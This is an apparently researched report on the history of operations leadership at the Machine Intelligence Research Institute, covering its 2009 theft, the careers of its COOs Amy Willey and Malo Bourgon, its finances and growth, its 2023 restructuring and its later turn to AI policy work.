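# Who Runs Operations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

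## MIRI and its operations staff before 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky incorporated it in Georgia on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January 2013. In this report, "MIRI" refers to the organisation under both names.

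The founders first meant to build a benevolent, self-improving AI themselves, and they gave that as MIRI's purpose on its early tax forms. Yudkowsky then came to think that such a system could threaten humanity. For about two decades MIRI did technical research on how to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, which is now called alignment research. It also did a good deal of community-building, and from 2006 to 2012 it ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had turned towards policy and public argument, and it now calls for an international halt to building smarter-than-human AI.

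The board of a US nonprofit, whose directors are mostly unpaid, approves the strategy, oversees the finances, and appoints or dismisses the chief executive. The chief executive decides what the organisation works on and speaks for it. Under the chief executive, a chief operating officer (COO) manages daily work such as staff, systems, events and offices, while a chief financial officer keeps the books, draws up the budget and controls who can move money. Until 2023 MIRI's chief executive had the title executive director and also sat on the board, though Michael Vassar led MIRI as president from 2009. For years MIRI was too small to fill all of these posts.

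MIRI is also a 501(c)(3), named after the section of the US tax code that covers charities. Yudkowsky (2001) announced in April of that year that MIRI had obtained this status and could take tax-deductible donations. A 501(c)(3) is also exempt from income tax, but in return for these benefits it must keep to charitable, scientific or educational purposes. It may spend only a limited share of its money on influencing legislation, and none on election campaigns. It must also file a public yearly return, Form 990, listing its income, spending and officers. These returns are some of the best evidence for who ran MIRI and when.

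### Amy Willey and the theft of 2009

Amy Willey, later Amy Willey Labenz, is the first COO on record at MIRI. She arrived as an intern in September 2009 and in November discovered that someone had embezzled from the institute. Partly because of that discovery, MIRI made her chief compliance officer in December, then promoted her to COO in April 2010. Most of these dates come from a message she sent to an editor of Timelines in May 2022, so they rest largely on her memory of events more than ten years earlier. The Timelines chronology also cites a list of accomplishments published by MIRI for the December appointment.

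Brandon Reinhart (2011), an outsider deciding whether to donate to MIRI, examined its tax returns in *SIAI—An Examination* and found $118,803 recorded as theft for 2009. That was nearly a fifth of the year's gross receipts, which Willey later put at $631,794.

MIRI has given two accounts of who took the money. In its 2009 return, as Reinhart quoted it in an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, MIRI reported a "misappropriation of assets, by a contractor". In July 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, wrote that two former employees had stolen the money. By then MIRI had won stipulated judgments (court judgments whose terms the parties agree on) against both for the full amounts, and had recovered several thousand dollars. Two is probably the right number, since Muehlhauser was writing after the judgments and MIRI had prepared the return while the case was still open. It is still unclear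 whether they were contractors or employees. Muehlhauser also once dated the theft to 2010, which must be a slip, because MIRI's return dates the discovery to November 2009.

The board discussed whether to report the theft. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a participant in that meeting recalled that the directors had expected donors to punish MIRI for the news. They reported it anyway, partly because they felt they owed donors honesty and partly because embezzlers who target nonprofits tend to move from one to the next until somebody prosecutes.

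A commenter on Reinhart's piece, who admitted to not knowing every detail, wrote that under new controls, board members could watch the bank accounts online and reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The board had largely turned over, and now consisted of three large recent donors plus Vassar and Yudkowsky. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* thought that only the president and the COO still had full access to the accounts. If that is right, Willey's job included much of what a chief financial officer would do elsewhere.

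### The size of the job in 2011

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, interviewed MIRI's staff and published his notes, with comments and corrections from Willey and a colleague. MIRI was spending around $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The notes list four full-time employees: Willey at around $50,000 a year, Vassar at $60,000, Yudkowsky at $80,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon at $36,000. MIRI also ran a visiting fellows programme, which provided room and board and cost about $15,000 a month. Its offices that year were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

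Karnofsky labelled the money figures rough estimates, and they do differ from the tax data. ProPublica's page of the returns, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists spending of $644,669 for 2010 and $955,744 for 2011. Part of the gap may come from the Singularity Summit, which the staff described to him as slightly profitable. MIRI took in $158,891 from its programmes in 2010, and Reinhart found that all such income in the returns he read came from the Summit. Subtracting that amount from the year's spending leaves about $486,000, close to the figure in the notes.

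Willey also ran the Summit as its executive producer from 2010 to 2012, in addition to being COO. It drew about 1,000 people a year, and programme income made up 30% of MIRI's revenue in 2011. MIRI had a staff of four, and her work also included feeding and housing fellows and guarding the bank account after a theft.

### Administration under Luke Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser started as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled that one of his first projects was to spend more than a hundred hours with the rest of the staff on MIRI's first strategic plan, which the board then ratified.

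A third of the core strategy in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) is about running the office, and it suggests what the office lacked. Every staff member was to get a job description and goals with dates, and to keep a work log that executives and the board could read. MIRI would publish policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and record keeping, find five independent board members, and have an outside accountant audit its finances. It would also arrange lines of credit, because paying salaries and renting event spaces caused "recurring cash-flow pinches".

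Parts of the plan took years to carry out. In July 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns, but that nobody could audit the books until a bookkeeper had put them in order. MIRI had interviewed one candidate and was arranging to see two more. He invited worried donors to earmark gifts for the audit and promised to personally make sure the money was used for it. The independent accountant's reports on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page start with the 2012 accounts. Those for 2012 through 2015 are reviews, a lighter check in which the accountant questions management and looks for anomalies without testing the records in depth. The first full audit covers 2016. The page now also includes the policies the plan called for.

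Muehlhauser also reduced the range of activities MIRI had to administer. In December 2012 MIRI sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and in 2013 it turned from public outreach to mathematical research. Programme income fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, and total spending fell by almost half, to $702,093. An executive assistant left in April 2013 because MIRI needed different support as a research organisation.

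### Who ran operations after Willey

Willey left at about the time of the Summit sale, and there is no record of MIRI filling the COO post again until 2016. ProPublica's officer lists for 2014 and 2015 show no COO, and they would very likely have included one, since they include even unpaid directors. There is no such list for 2013.

The best evidence for 2013 is a conversation that October between MIRI's leaders and three outside critics, including Karnofsky. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky asks who is doing what, and Yudkowsky answers that "Luke, Louie, and Malo are running all the administrative stuff" and organising the workshops. He means Luke Muehlhauser, Louie Helm and Malo Bourgon. Muehlhauser adds fundraising, small pilot projects, grant applications, documents and the website to the list. This is one remark, but it comes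 from a founder who had no reason to distort the facts.

Helm is the least documented of the three. In December 2010 he announced a fundraiser in which two donors matched gifts up to $125,000, and in 2011 he offered on the forum LessWrong to coordinate volunteer fundraisers. On MIRI's blog, he posted its newsletters from mid-2012 and described how he and Kevin Fischer had adjusted MIRI's account with Google Grants, which gives nonprofits $10,000 a month of free search advertising, until MIRI used the full amount three months in a row. All of this is fundraising and communications work, which suggests that the systems and events fell mostly to Bourgon, but there is no record of Helm's title or the exact split of duties. There is also no record of who took over Willey's work in the first months of 2013.

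It is equally unclear who managed MIRI's finances. Fischer is listed as treasurer and an unpaid director in 2014, and the 2015 list has no treasurer. The executive director also changed in 2015. Krakovna (2015) reported in *MIRI's New Executive Director* that Nate Soares was replacing Muehlhauser, who had taken a research job at GiveWell. Soares led MIRI for about nine months without a COO.

### What Bourgon and Vermeer built

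Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer were close friends from the University of Guelph in Ontario. Both joined MIRI in 2012 and worked as program management analysts, a title that covered almost all non-research work. Bourgon had studied electrical, software and systems engineering. His master's project was about detecting inefficient electric motors while they ran, to cut waste.

The main account of their work is MIRI's March 2016 announcement that Bourgon would become COO. In it, MIRI credits Muehlhauser with the vision and planning behind its turn into a mature research organisation, and Bourgon with most of the implementation. According to the announcement, nearly every system or piece of software at MIRI was the work of Bourgon, either alone or with Vermeer. A promotion announcement is bound to flatter, but several of its claims can be checked against other records, and they hold up.

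Bourgon coordinated MIRI's first research workshops, which brought in mathematicians and programmers for several days to a few weeks of joint work. Timelines lists one workshop in November 2012, five in 2013, one in 2014 and six shorter ones in 2015. MIRI also found staff through the workshops, and Bourgon set up the recruitment process around them. The clearest recruiting success was Soares, who attended the December 2013 workshop while working at Google, was on MIRI's staff by March 2014, and became executive director in June 2015.

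Many of the people MIRI wanted to hire lived abroad. A US employer usually has to petition the government for a visa to hire a foreign researcher, and a tiny office can easily get the documents or deadlines wrong. Bourgon created a standard procedure for this, which MIRI credits with allowing it to hire Benya Fallenstein, Katja Grace and other researchers. He also standardised how MIRI produced papers and reports. He ran a volunteer programme too, but it did less well and was inactive by 2016.

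Bourgon also designed the fundraising software, including graphs that showed donors a campaign's progress live. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation selected MIRI to take part in Silicon Valley Gives (SV Gives), a one-day drive for local charities on 6 May 2014. Bourgon developed MIRI's strategy for the day and led its execution, while Helm announced the event on the blog beforehand and posted live updates during it. MIRI received $171,575 in donations and prizes in 24 hours.

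At least $61,330 of that, more than a third, came from outside MIRI's usual donors. This is probably the more informative figure, because regular supporters may use a one-day drive to make gifts they would have made later anyway. MIRI does not separate prizes from donations in either figure, so it is hard to tell exactly how much new donors gave. MIRI spent $947,787 in all of 2014, according to ProPublica's data, so the day brought in enough to run the institute for about nine weeks.

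## Malo Bourgon as chief operating officer, 2016 to 2023

On 30 March 2016, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that Malo Bourgon was the new COO. Soares described Bourgon as second-in-command and put him in charge of the operations staff, events, finances and internal systems. Bourgon would also help with strategy and outreach, and had recently begun to represent MIRI in meetings with philanthropic organisations, government agencies and AI companies. Soares expected the change to free up time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research.

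Bourgon was also treasurer, an office missing from the 2015 list. ProPublica lists his title as "COO/Treasurer" in every return from 2016 to 2022. He earned $76,394 in 2016, slightly more than Soares, who earned $70,000. Siviq's *Malo Bourgon*, a page of data from the same returns, shows him working 60 hours a week in all seven years. The figure is probably an estimate, since it is round and never changes, but it suggests that MIRI considered the job more than full-time.

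The returns also show how fast the organisation grew. These are ProPublica's figures, rounded except for Bourgon's pay:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end | Bourgon's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.4M | $1.8M | $3.1M | $76,394 |
| 2017 | $5.9M | $2.1M | $7.6M | $79,411 |
| 2018 | $5.7M | $3.7M | $8.9M | $78,891 |
| 2019 | $4.8M | $6.1M | $8.6M | $98,138 |
| 2020 | $7.8M | $7.7M | $9.6M | $99,896 |
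| 2021 | $25.6M | $6.8M | $29.6M | $108,186 |
| 2022 | $1.9M | $5.3M | $23.8M | $146,510 |

Spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020. Over the same period, pay for non-executive staff rose nearly sixfold, from $641,934 to $3,694,257.

### Growth from 2016 to 2019

Money was still fairly tight in Bourgon's first year. The 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 of its $750,000 goal, from 251 donors. MIRI called it the second-biggest fundraiser it had run, and made up the shortfall with gifts in November and December.

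MIRI's revenue more than doubled in 2017. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Cryptocurrency prices peaked that December, and donations of cryptocurrency made up 42% of the year's contributions. MIRI had also started new lines of research that needed programmers as well as mathematicians, and it planned to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2019. MIRI (2017) based its fundraising targets on how fast it could grow while keeping a year and a half of spending in reserve.

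Operations did much of the work of that expansion. Bourgon described the spending in MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019). MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers considering work on AI safety, partly to find recruits, and paid for everyone who came. It hosted nine research interns for about two and a half months each, at a cost of about $170,000, and helped run a summer programme that drew more than 170 applications for 30 places. It also hired more operations staff, raised some salaries that had been well below market rates, and spent more than planned on lawyers to get visas for staff.

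MIRI also needed a bigger office, and finding one in Berkeley was harder than Bourgon had expected. The best space was available from 1 November 2018, about two months before MIRI could move in. Other prospective tenants liked its open layout but MIRI did not, so MIRI had to pay for the renovation itself. Securing, renovating and fitting out the space cost about $300,000. Bourgon thought MIRI would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse on its original budget.

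All this brought 2018 spending to just over $3.75 million by Bourgon's count, compared with the $2.8 million he had projected a year earlier. The tax return has a slightly lower figure, probably because accountants treat a renovation as an asset and spread its cost over several years.

Bourgon also wrote MIRI's 2018 fundraiser post, which described how he made his budgets (MIRI, 2018). He estimated a range for each major category of spending and combined the ranges in a model, leaving out one-off costs such as moving. Nearly all the uncertainty came from the number of researchers MIRI would hire. The model put 2019 spending at $4.4 million to $5.5 million, with a best guess of $4.8 million. MIRI had raised about $4.3 million so far in 2018, so he set the first fundraising target at $500,000, the amount still needed to cover expected spending in 2019.

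The campaign passed that target, raising $951,817 from 348 donors in five weeks (MIRI, 2019). Colm Ó Riain, the head of growth, helped Bourgon with fundraising. In *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, Ó Riain (2019) counted over $62,000 from employers who match their staff's donations. He had also worked on a tax-advantaged way for Canadians to give. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum used it to donate $1.02 million in 2018, then MIRI's largest single gift from an individual.

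By the next winter MIRI had nearly met its hiring goal. Bourgon also wrote the 2019 fundraiser post, which reported eight new research staff in two years and a ninth due in February 2020, who would bring the research team to 20 (MIRI, 2019). MIRI had about 30 staff around then, so perhaps ten people did everything else. They ran another eight workshops in 2019 and expected to run ten in 2020. Bourgon asked donors for $1 million, which would leave MIRI with cash for 15 to 18 months.

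MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, above the range he had given. He forecast spending of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020.

### The pandemic and the search for a campus

MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas in March 2020. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Bourgon described researchers living and working together in quarantine groups while the office was unavailable. Many of them liked it and felt that sharing a quiet place with colleagues sped up research and coordination, but the same update reported that MIRI's main research programme had made little progress.

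When MIRI (2023) announced its new leadership, Soares listed among Bourgon's achievements "acquiring a rural residence" for all staff who wanted to avoid cities during the pandemic, and getting it running smoothly. It is unclear whether MIRI bought or rented the place, but renting seems more likely. In December 2020 Bourgon expected the year's spending to be slightly above $7.4 million, about $600,000 more than his best guess of $6.8 million, and he attributed most of the difference to relocating staff and taking precautions against the virus. That would hardly have covered buying a property for a good part of the staff on top of the other costs. A few months later, MIRI was also looking for a rural property to buy, which suggests it didn't already own one.

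MIRI had been considering a move away from the San Francisco Bay Area for several years, partly because of the housing crisis there, and its good experience in 2020 had strengthened the idea. In the first half of 2021 it looked seriously for a campus with one or more buildings on at least 20 acres, and ideally 50. It wanted room to build, enough quiet for long walks, and a city close enough for restaurants and company. Blake Borgeson, a board member, led the search, and he and Alex Vermeer did most of the work. Vermeer also took suggestions of properties by email.

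After hundreds of hours, they had listed 30 promising areas of the United States and had two favourites, Bellingham in Washington state and Peekskill, north of New York City. People outside MIRI objected that both were too far from a big city, and worried that MIRI would struggle to hire, especially people whose partners also needed jobs.

By the end of June 2021 MIRI had decided to stay in Berkeley. Its research plans had become so uncertain that it did not want to pay for a campus when it could only guess what the organisation would look like in two or five years. Bellingham had also come to seem isolated and dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country. MIRI planned instead to let more staff live and work away from Berkeley over the following year.

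### The gifts of 2021

MIRI held no fundraiser in the winter of 2020. Bourgon wrote that its research was in transition and that he would rather make the case to donors once the plans were more solid. MIRI could afford to wait, since it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, apparently part of a grant of about $7.7 million.

In May 2021, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts worth almost $20 million together. An anonymous investor, who had given about $1 million in 2017, donated 3,001 MKR, tokens that give holders a say in running the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave 1,050 units of its currency, ether, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts made up more than three quarters of all contributions in 2021.

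MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and could not spend the remaining $5.6 million until 2025. This schedule made the gift less useful for rapid expansion, but it gave Bourgon several years of predictable income to plan around.

MIRI was shrinking its research, and Bourgon reported in December 2020 that some staff were leaving as it moved away from the programme begun in 2017. According to MIRI (2024), yearly spending between 2019 and 2023 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, and MIRI did not need to raise more money for some time because it had received large gifts and scaled back its research ambitions. Spending peaked in 2020, when the team was at its largest, and was lowest in 2022, after the cuts, according to MIRI (2025).

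MIRI reported 32 employees on its 2022 tax return, slightly more than the 30 it had in early 2020. The account of a smaller team could still be right, because the tax return figure covers everyone employed at any point in the year, including people who left.

MIRI spent more than it received in both 2022 and 2023. Its total assets were $23.8 million at the end of 2022 and $19.8 million a year later, so it held roughly $20 million when it announced the new leadership in October 2023. About $8 million of the anonymous donor's gift was then still reserved for 2024 and 2025.

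### How the job grew

Bourgon gradually handed over much of what Soares had assigned him in 2016. Vermeer took on the operations team, and by October 2023 had been running it "for some time", according to the announcement. MIRI's staff biography *Alex Vermeer* also credits him with improving workshops and coordinating the recruitment of researchers and the production of technical papers, all of which Bourgon had helped to set up before 2016. Jimmy Rintjema, who had worked for MIRI since 2015, took over more and more of the business side, including finances and human resources. There are no dates for these handovers, and Bourgon formally remained responsible for the finances as treasurer in the 2022 return.

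In return, he took on work closer to a chief executive's. The clearest public sign is that he explained MIRI to its supporters. Bourgon wrote the reviews of 2017 and 2018 and the two fundraiser posts, so from late 2018 he was doing much of the fundraising work that Soares had hoped to have more time for. By the end of 2020 he was covering more than budgets and hiring. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) presents him, as COO, reviewing the past year and discussing the organisation's future plans.

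His pay was slow to reflect this, rising by less than half between 2016 and 2021 and then by 35% in 2022 alone. Even so, several researchers earned more. The programmer Edward Kmett, whom MIRI hired in 2018, received $599,902 in 2021, over five times Bourgon's pay. Soares began earning more than Bourgon in 2018 and continued to do so.

In a comment after the 2023 announcement, Bourgon wrote that over about seven years as COO he had taken on more and more of the responsibility that most organisations give to their senior leader. Soares also credited him with running MIRI day to day for many years. Bourgon's posts from those years support both accounts, though both men had good reason to present the handover as natural.

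Bourgon added that Soares "was definitely still the one in charge", and so strongly influenced MIRI's culture and how its staff saw their situation. The 2020 update supports this. Bourgon wrote it, but he quoted Soares for its most important news, that the main research programme had largely failed. Soares explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main focus.

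## The 2023 restructuring

In February 2023 MIRI began a trial with Bourgon as its chief executive. It made the change official in June and announced it in an October post by Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager. By then MIRI had rearranged most of its leadership. It still supported several technical research programmes, but broad public communication had replaced research as its top priority.

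The public campaign began around the same time as the trial. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February, and in March *TIME* magazine published his article calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. According to MIRI, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The prevailing view at MIRI had long been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people into building it faster. Duleba wrote in October that many of her colleagues now thought silence could no longer help. Seven months of media appearances and polling had also persuaded them that the public was far more receptive than they had expected.

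Bourgon's trial probably did not begin as part of a new strategy, although MIRI announced the new leadership and the new priority together. In the comments on the announcement, a staff member recalled that MIRI had joined the calls to stop building advanced AI by late December 2022, mostly on principle and for lack of better ideas. MIRI became optimistic about policy later, mostly during 2023.

### The seven appointments

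Five of the seven people in the announcement already worked at MIRI.

| Post | Holder | Previous role | New duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive officer (CEO) | Malo Bourgon | COO | Leads MIRI, with much more authority over its decisions and direction |
| President | Nate Soares | Executive director | Guides vision and strategy; stays on the board |
| Chair of the board | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Board member and senior research fellow | Chairs the board |
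| Chief operating officer (COO) | Alex Vermeer | Already running the operations team | Oversees operations; helps Bourgon find and remove whatever most limits MIRI's work |
| Chief financial officer (CFO) | Jimmy Rintjema | Business operations, since 2015 | Runs finances and human resources, with more authority |
| Research manager | Lisa Thiergart | New senior hire | Manages research staff and projects, plans research strategy and builds new teams |
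| Communications manager | Gretta Duleba | New senior hire | Leads the communications team |

Edwin Evans, the previous chair, stayed on the board. MIRI said Yudkowsky's views already carried great weight in its strategy and making him chair would reflect this. It gave similar reasons for promoting Vermeer and Rintjema, who had already been doing much of the work. The larger changes were Bourgon's extra authority and the two senior hires.

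Thiergart is a computer scientist who studied at the Technical University of Munich and Georgia Tech. She had worked for several years in machine learning laboratories and startups, and had trained in technology management and entrepreneurship. She had also spent eight months on alignment research at SERI MATS, a training programme for people entering the field. Her projects included studying the internal workings of AI models, training robots with human feedback, and working on whole brain emulation, the idea of running a copy of a human brain on a computer. She also advised the Foresight Alignment Fund on grants.

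Duleba had managed large groups of software engineers at Google, where she worked on Maps and Analytics, and had then become an independent relationship counsellor. Bourgon approached her about helping with MIRI's communications, and she helped edit the *TIME* article before joining the staff. Her job was to find short, effective ways to explain the dangers of smarter-than-human AI and what MIRI thought people should do about them. She would work with Rob Bensinger and Colm Ó Riain, and with Soares and Yudkowsky, who were MIRI's best-known writers and board members.

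One reader asked why MIRI treated communications as so separate from research. Duleba replied that the ideas MIRI needed to explain were far from the research frontier. Reporters often asked, for example, why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI, and she thought answering this took no research background. Her team had listed a couple of dozen such questions, most of them about as difficult. She acknowledged that MIRI had explained its own research poorly, partly because it had deliberately kept the work secret, but improving this was not her first priority.

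### Titles, duties and research budgets

US nonprofits commonly call their chief executive "executive director". At MIRI, "director" also means a board member, so MIRI prefers to use it only in the titles of people on its board. Soares was on the board but Bourgon was not, so Bourgon's title became "CEO".

MIRI's board can dismiss the chief executive. Yudkowsky now chaired the board and Soares was a member, and both also worked in the organisation that Bourgon ran. Bourgon had gained a lot of authority, but in practice he would have found it hard to take MIRI in a direction that both men opposed.

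Bourgon had been both COO and treasurer, and MIRI divided the work between Vermeer, who took the operations team, and Rintjema, who took finances and human resources. In many organisations, human resources would belong to the COO. According to MIRI's *Our Team* staff page, which postdates the change, Rintjema also handles regulatory compliance and works remotely from Ontario.

After the split, the head of operations was no longer in charge of the finances. That is a sensible safeguard after the 2009 theft, although MIRI did not give it as a reason for the split.

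Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget. These budgets were in addition to the funding for research that MIRI supported as a whole. The announcement did not include the amounts.

A chief executive would normally settle such a disagreement by choosing, but separate budgets allowed a project to go ahead if only one of the three believed in it. This made some sense after the main research programme had failed and nobody at MIRI had a strong claim to know what would work. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky also thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. But the budgets could spread a small research staff over unrelated projects, and two of the three people receiving them sat on the board that granted them.

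### Low morale and the status quo

MIRI described the change partly as a recognition of how it already worked, and Soares called it "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo". In the same statement, he wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. He thought wider awareness of AI had since opened social and political possibilities, and that Bourgon was better placed than he was to use many of them.

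Thoth Hermes, a pseudonymous reader on LessWrong, asked whether these statements conflicted. If morale was low, why should the status quo continue?

Bourgon replied that MIRI's staff were on average pretty pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI, and that most of them had felt the situation grow increasingly dire over the past few years. Since losing faith in the main research programme, Soares and Yudkowsky had found no new approach that gave them much hope. They also showed their despair openly, and Bourgon thought it had been "rough" for MIRI to get so much of it from both its chief executive and its founder.

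While Bourgon was COO, the culture still depended heavily on Soares. As CEO, Bourgon would be much more directly responsible for it. He considered himself stronger than Soares in some parts of managing and leading people, and he hoped to "rally the troops" more successfully.

This answers most of the objection. Bourgon's daily duties changed less than his authority, and he was arguing that a COO can run nearly everything and still have little influence over morale. But by his own account, a new chief executive could remove only some of the causes of low morale. He could not make AI less dangerous or revive the failed research, and the two men whose despair had weighed on the staff were now president and chair of the board. Any improvement depended largely on whether the new public work gave people at MIRI a reason for hope.

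Thoth Hermes was not satisfied and asked why MIRI thought displaying despair worked better than keeping spirits up, though Bourgon had not argued that it did. Another participant explained that Soares and Yudkowsky showed despair because it reflected what they believed. Someone else defended their bluntness, saying that optimistic people had kept failing to take in the arguments until a few writers decided to be extremely clear. These are reasons to be candid with the public, and they do not contradict Bourgon's point that constant gloom from the leadership was hard on staff.

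In a separate discussion, Thoth Hermes criticized MIRI more broadly, calling it under Soares one of its most "ideologically conformist" versions. He thought critics should blame MIRI's ideas and policies, including its secrecy, rather than Soares's personality or communication style. In his view, Soares carried out those policies but had not decided on them alone. He predicted that if people blamed Soares personally, MIRI would quietly replace him with someone who ran it in much the same way.

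This objection is harder to answer, because MIRI chose Soares's deputy of seven years and kept Soares and Yudkowsky in charge of much of the strategy. MIRI was becoming more open, at least about the risks of AI, but that change had begun before Bourgon formally took over, so it is weak evidence of whether he would run MIRI differently.

### Whether to create a policy division

MIRI wanted governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, but the new structure had no policy department. A commenter on MIRI's announcement asked whether this was a mistake. He argued that Congress was unusually keen to learn about AI, and that until recently almost nobody had been making MIRI's case to it. The Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group, was now trying to do so. He suggested that MIRI either start its own policy team or take a larger role in running the center, for instance by helping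 it hire and stationing people in Washington.

Duleba replied that MIRI's status as a 501(c)(3) charity limited how much of its budget, including salaried staff time, it could spend on policy. Bourgon and Yudkowsky already spent part of their time on policy. She thought MIRI was unlikely to build a whole division. It would instead advise the Center for AI Policy and other allies on technical questions, which she considered a good use of its resources.

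The legal limit leaves more room than her answer might suggest. It applies only to lobbying on legislation, which is one part of policy work. A charity can choose to have its lobbying measured by what it spends. The amount allowed then depends on the organisation's size and can never exceed $1 million a year, according to *Measuring lobbying activity*, guidance from the US tax agency, the IRS. Under the tax code's sliding scale, a charity that spent $5.3 million, as MIRI did in 2022, could spend about $415,000 on lobbying, enough to pay for a small team. MIRI could also have studied AI policy or explained the risks to officials without all of that work counting as lobbying.

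The commenter suggested that MIRI get around the limit by setting up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such groups may lobby much more freely, but their donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. He believed that setting one up was fairly easy and that many charities already had one. He added that the idea mattered only if the law was holding MIRI back.

Bourgon's reply suggests that MIRI's lack of policy experience was a bigger obstacle than the tax problem. A sister organisation would have solved only the tax problem. Bourgon and a few colleagues had been coordinating with organisations that worked more directly on policy and had talked to people they already knew in government, and he expected to continue with both. But he found it much less clear that MIRI should make direct discussions with policymakers an important focus, because this was "pretty far outside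 of our area of expertise". He was interested in exploring the idea with people who knew the field.

The *TIME* article offered some evidence for his caution. Yudkowsky had written that states should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and the commenter thought this wording had made his point easy to attack. Duleba agreed that it was a mistake. She wrote that MIRI had not foreseen how people would receive the sentence, and would probably have worked on it more if it had. The commenter also wanted MIRI to criticise existing policy proposals, as it had long done with other people's alignment research. Duleba accepted that it could do more, though she leaned towards describing what would be almost good enough.

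On 6 December 2023, about two months after the announcement, Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk at the invitation of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) explains why he expected humanity to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Schumer opened the meeting by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. In the discussion, Bourgon told the participants that the approach of the past fifty years would not work for the general AI systems to come. He later wrote that at the start of the year MIRI would not have predicted so much interest.

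## The leadership and its teams from 2024 to 2026

A month after the Senate forum, Bourgon published MIRI's strategy for 2024. Its three objectives were to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to keep funding a range of research. Bourgon expected policy and communications to rank above research from then on. MIRI had changed its main focus several times before, but always to some form of research or community-building.

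He thought the new plan, policy work, was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. If governments were not ready to halt AI development, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop it later.

One colleague disagreed in a footnote, saying that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that they wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. A month later, MIRI set up a team to do much of that work.

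Some readers doubted that MIRI could make the change. One supporter pointed out that MIRI may have hired its staff for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, while policy and outreach might need quite different skills. A harsher reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put other people off technical research.

MIRI dealt with the staffing problem mostly by hiring people from outside for the new teams. A few existing staff moved to these teams, including Peter Barnett, who had joined in December 2022 to work on technical alignment and switched to governance. Many of the earlier researchers left. MIRI had expected a research team of 20 in early 2020. In May 2026 its *Team* page listed only four researchers without a governance title, apart from Soares and Yudkowsky.

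### The Technical Governance Team

Lisa Thiergart founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024, less than a year after joining MIRI as research manager. According to *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), the team consisted of Thiergart and Barnett that April, and they wanted five to eight people by the end of the year. They planned to study the technical side of regulation and advise policymakers. One early subject was the weaknesses of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out the safeguards they will use as their models become more capable.

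By May the team had responded to consultations by two US agencies, on AI models that anyone can download and on how the government buys AI, and by the United Nations, on its interim report about governing AI (MIRI listed all three in that month's newsletter). It also published two papers in 2024, one on what tests of AI models can and cannot do to prevent catastrophes and the other on how countries could check compliance with an agreement on AI. MIRI (2026) summarised the second paper around three tasks: tracking where AI chips are, making sure nobody uses them for large training runs, and evaluating what AI models can do.

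In 2025 the team worked with Soares, Yudkowsky and others on a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, then expanded it into a fuller international agreement. In another paper, the team compared four ways the world could govern AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI already held this view before the team existed, so the team's conclusion is weak evidence that the view is correct. The treaty is probably more useful than the paper to a sceptical official, because it sets out what a halt would involve.

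Thiergart left MIRI in about the middle of 2025. She had arrived in summer 2023 and, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, her staff biography at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), spent two years at MIRI. She became senior director of IST's SL5 Task Force. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection strong enough to withstand a priority attack by a nation state, and the task force wanted US AI companies to be able to adopt it within one to three months of deciding to. According to a later biography, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, she now runs a security lab she founded, also called Security Level 5, which is building prototypes of secure data centres.

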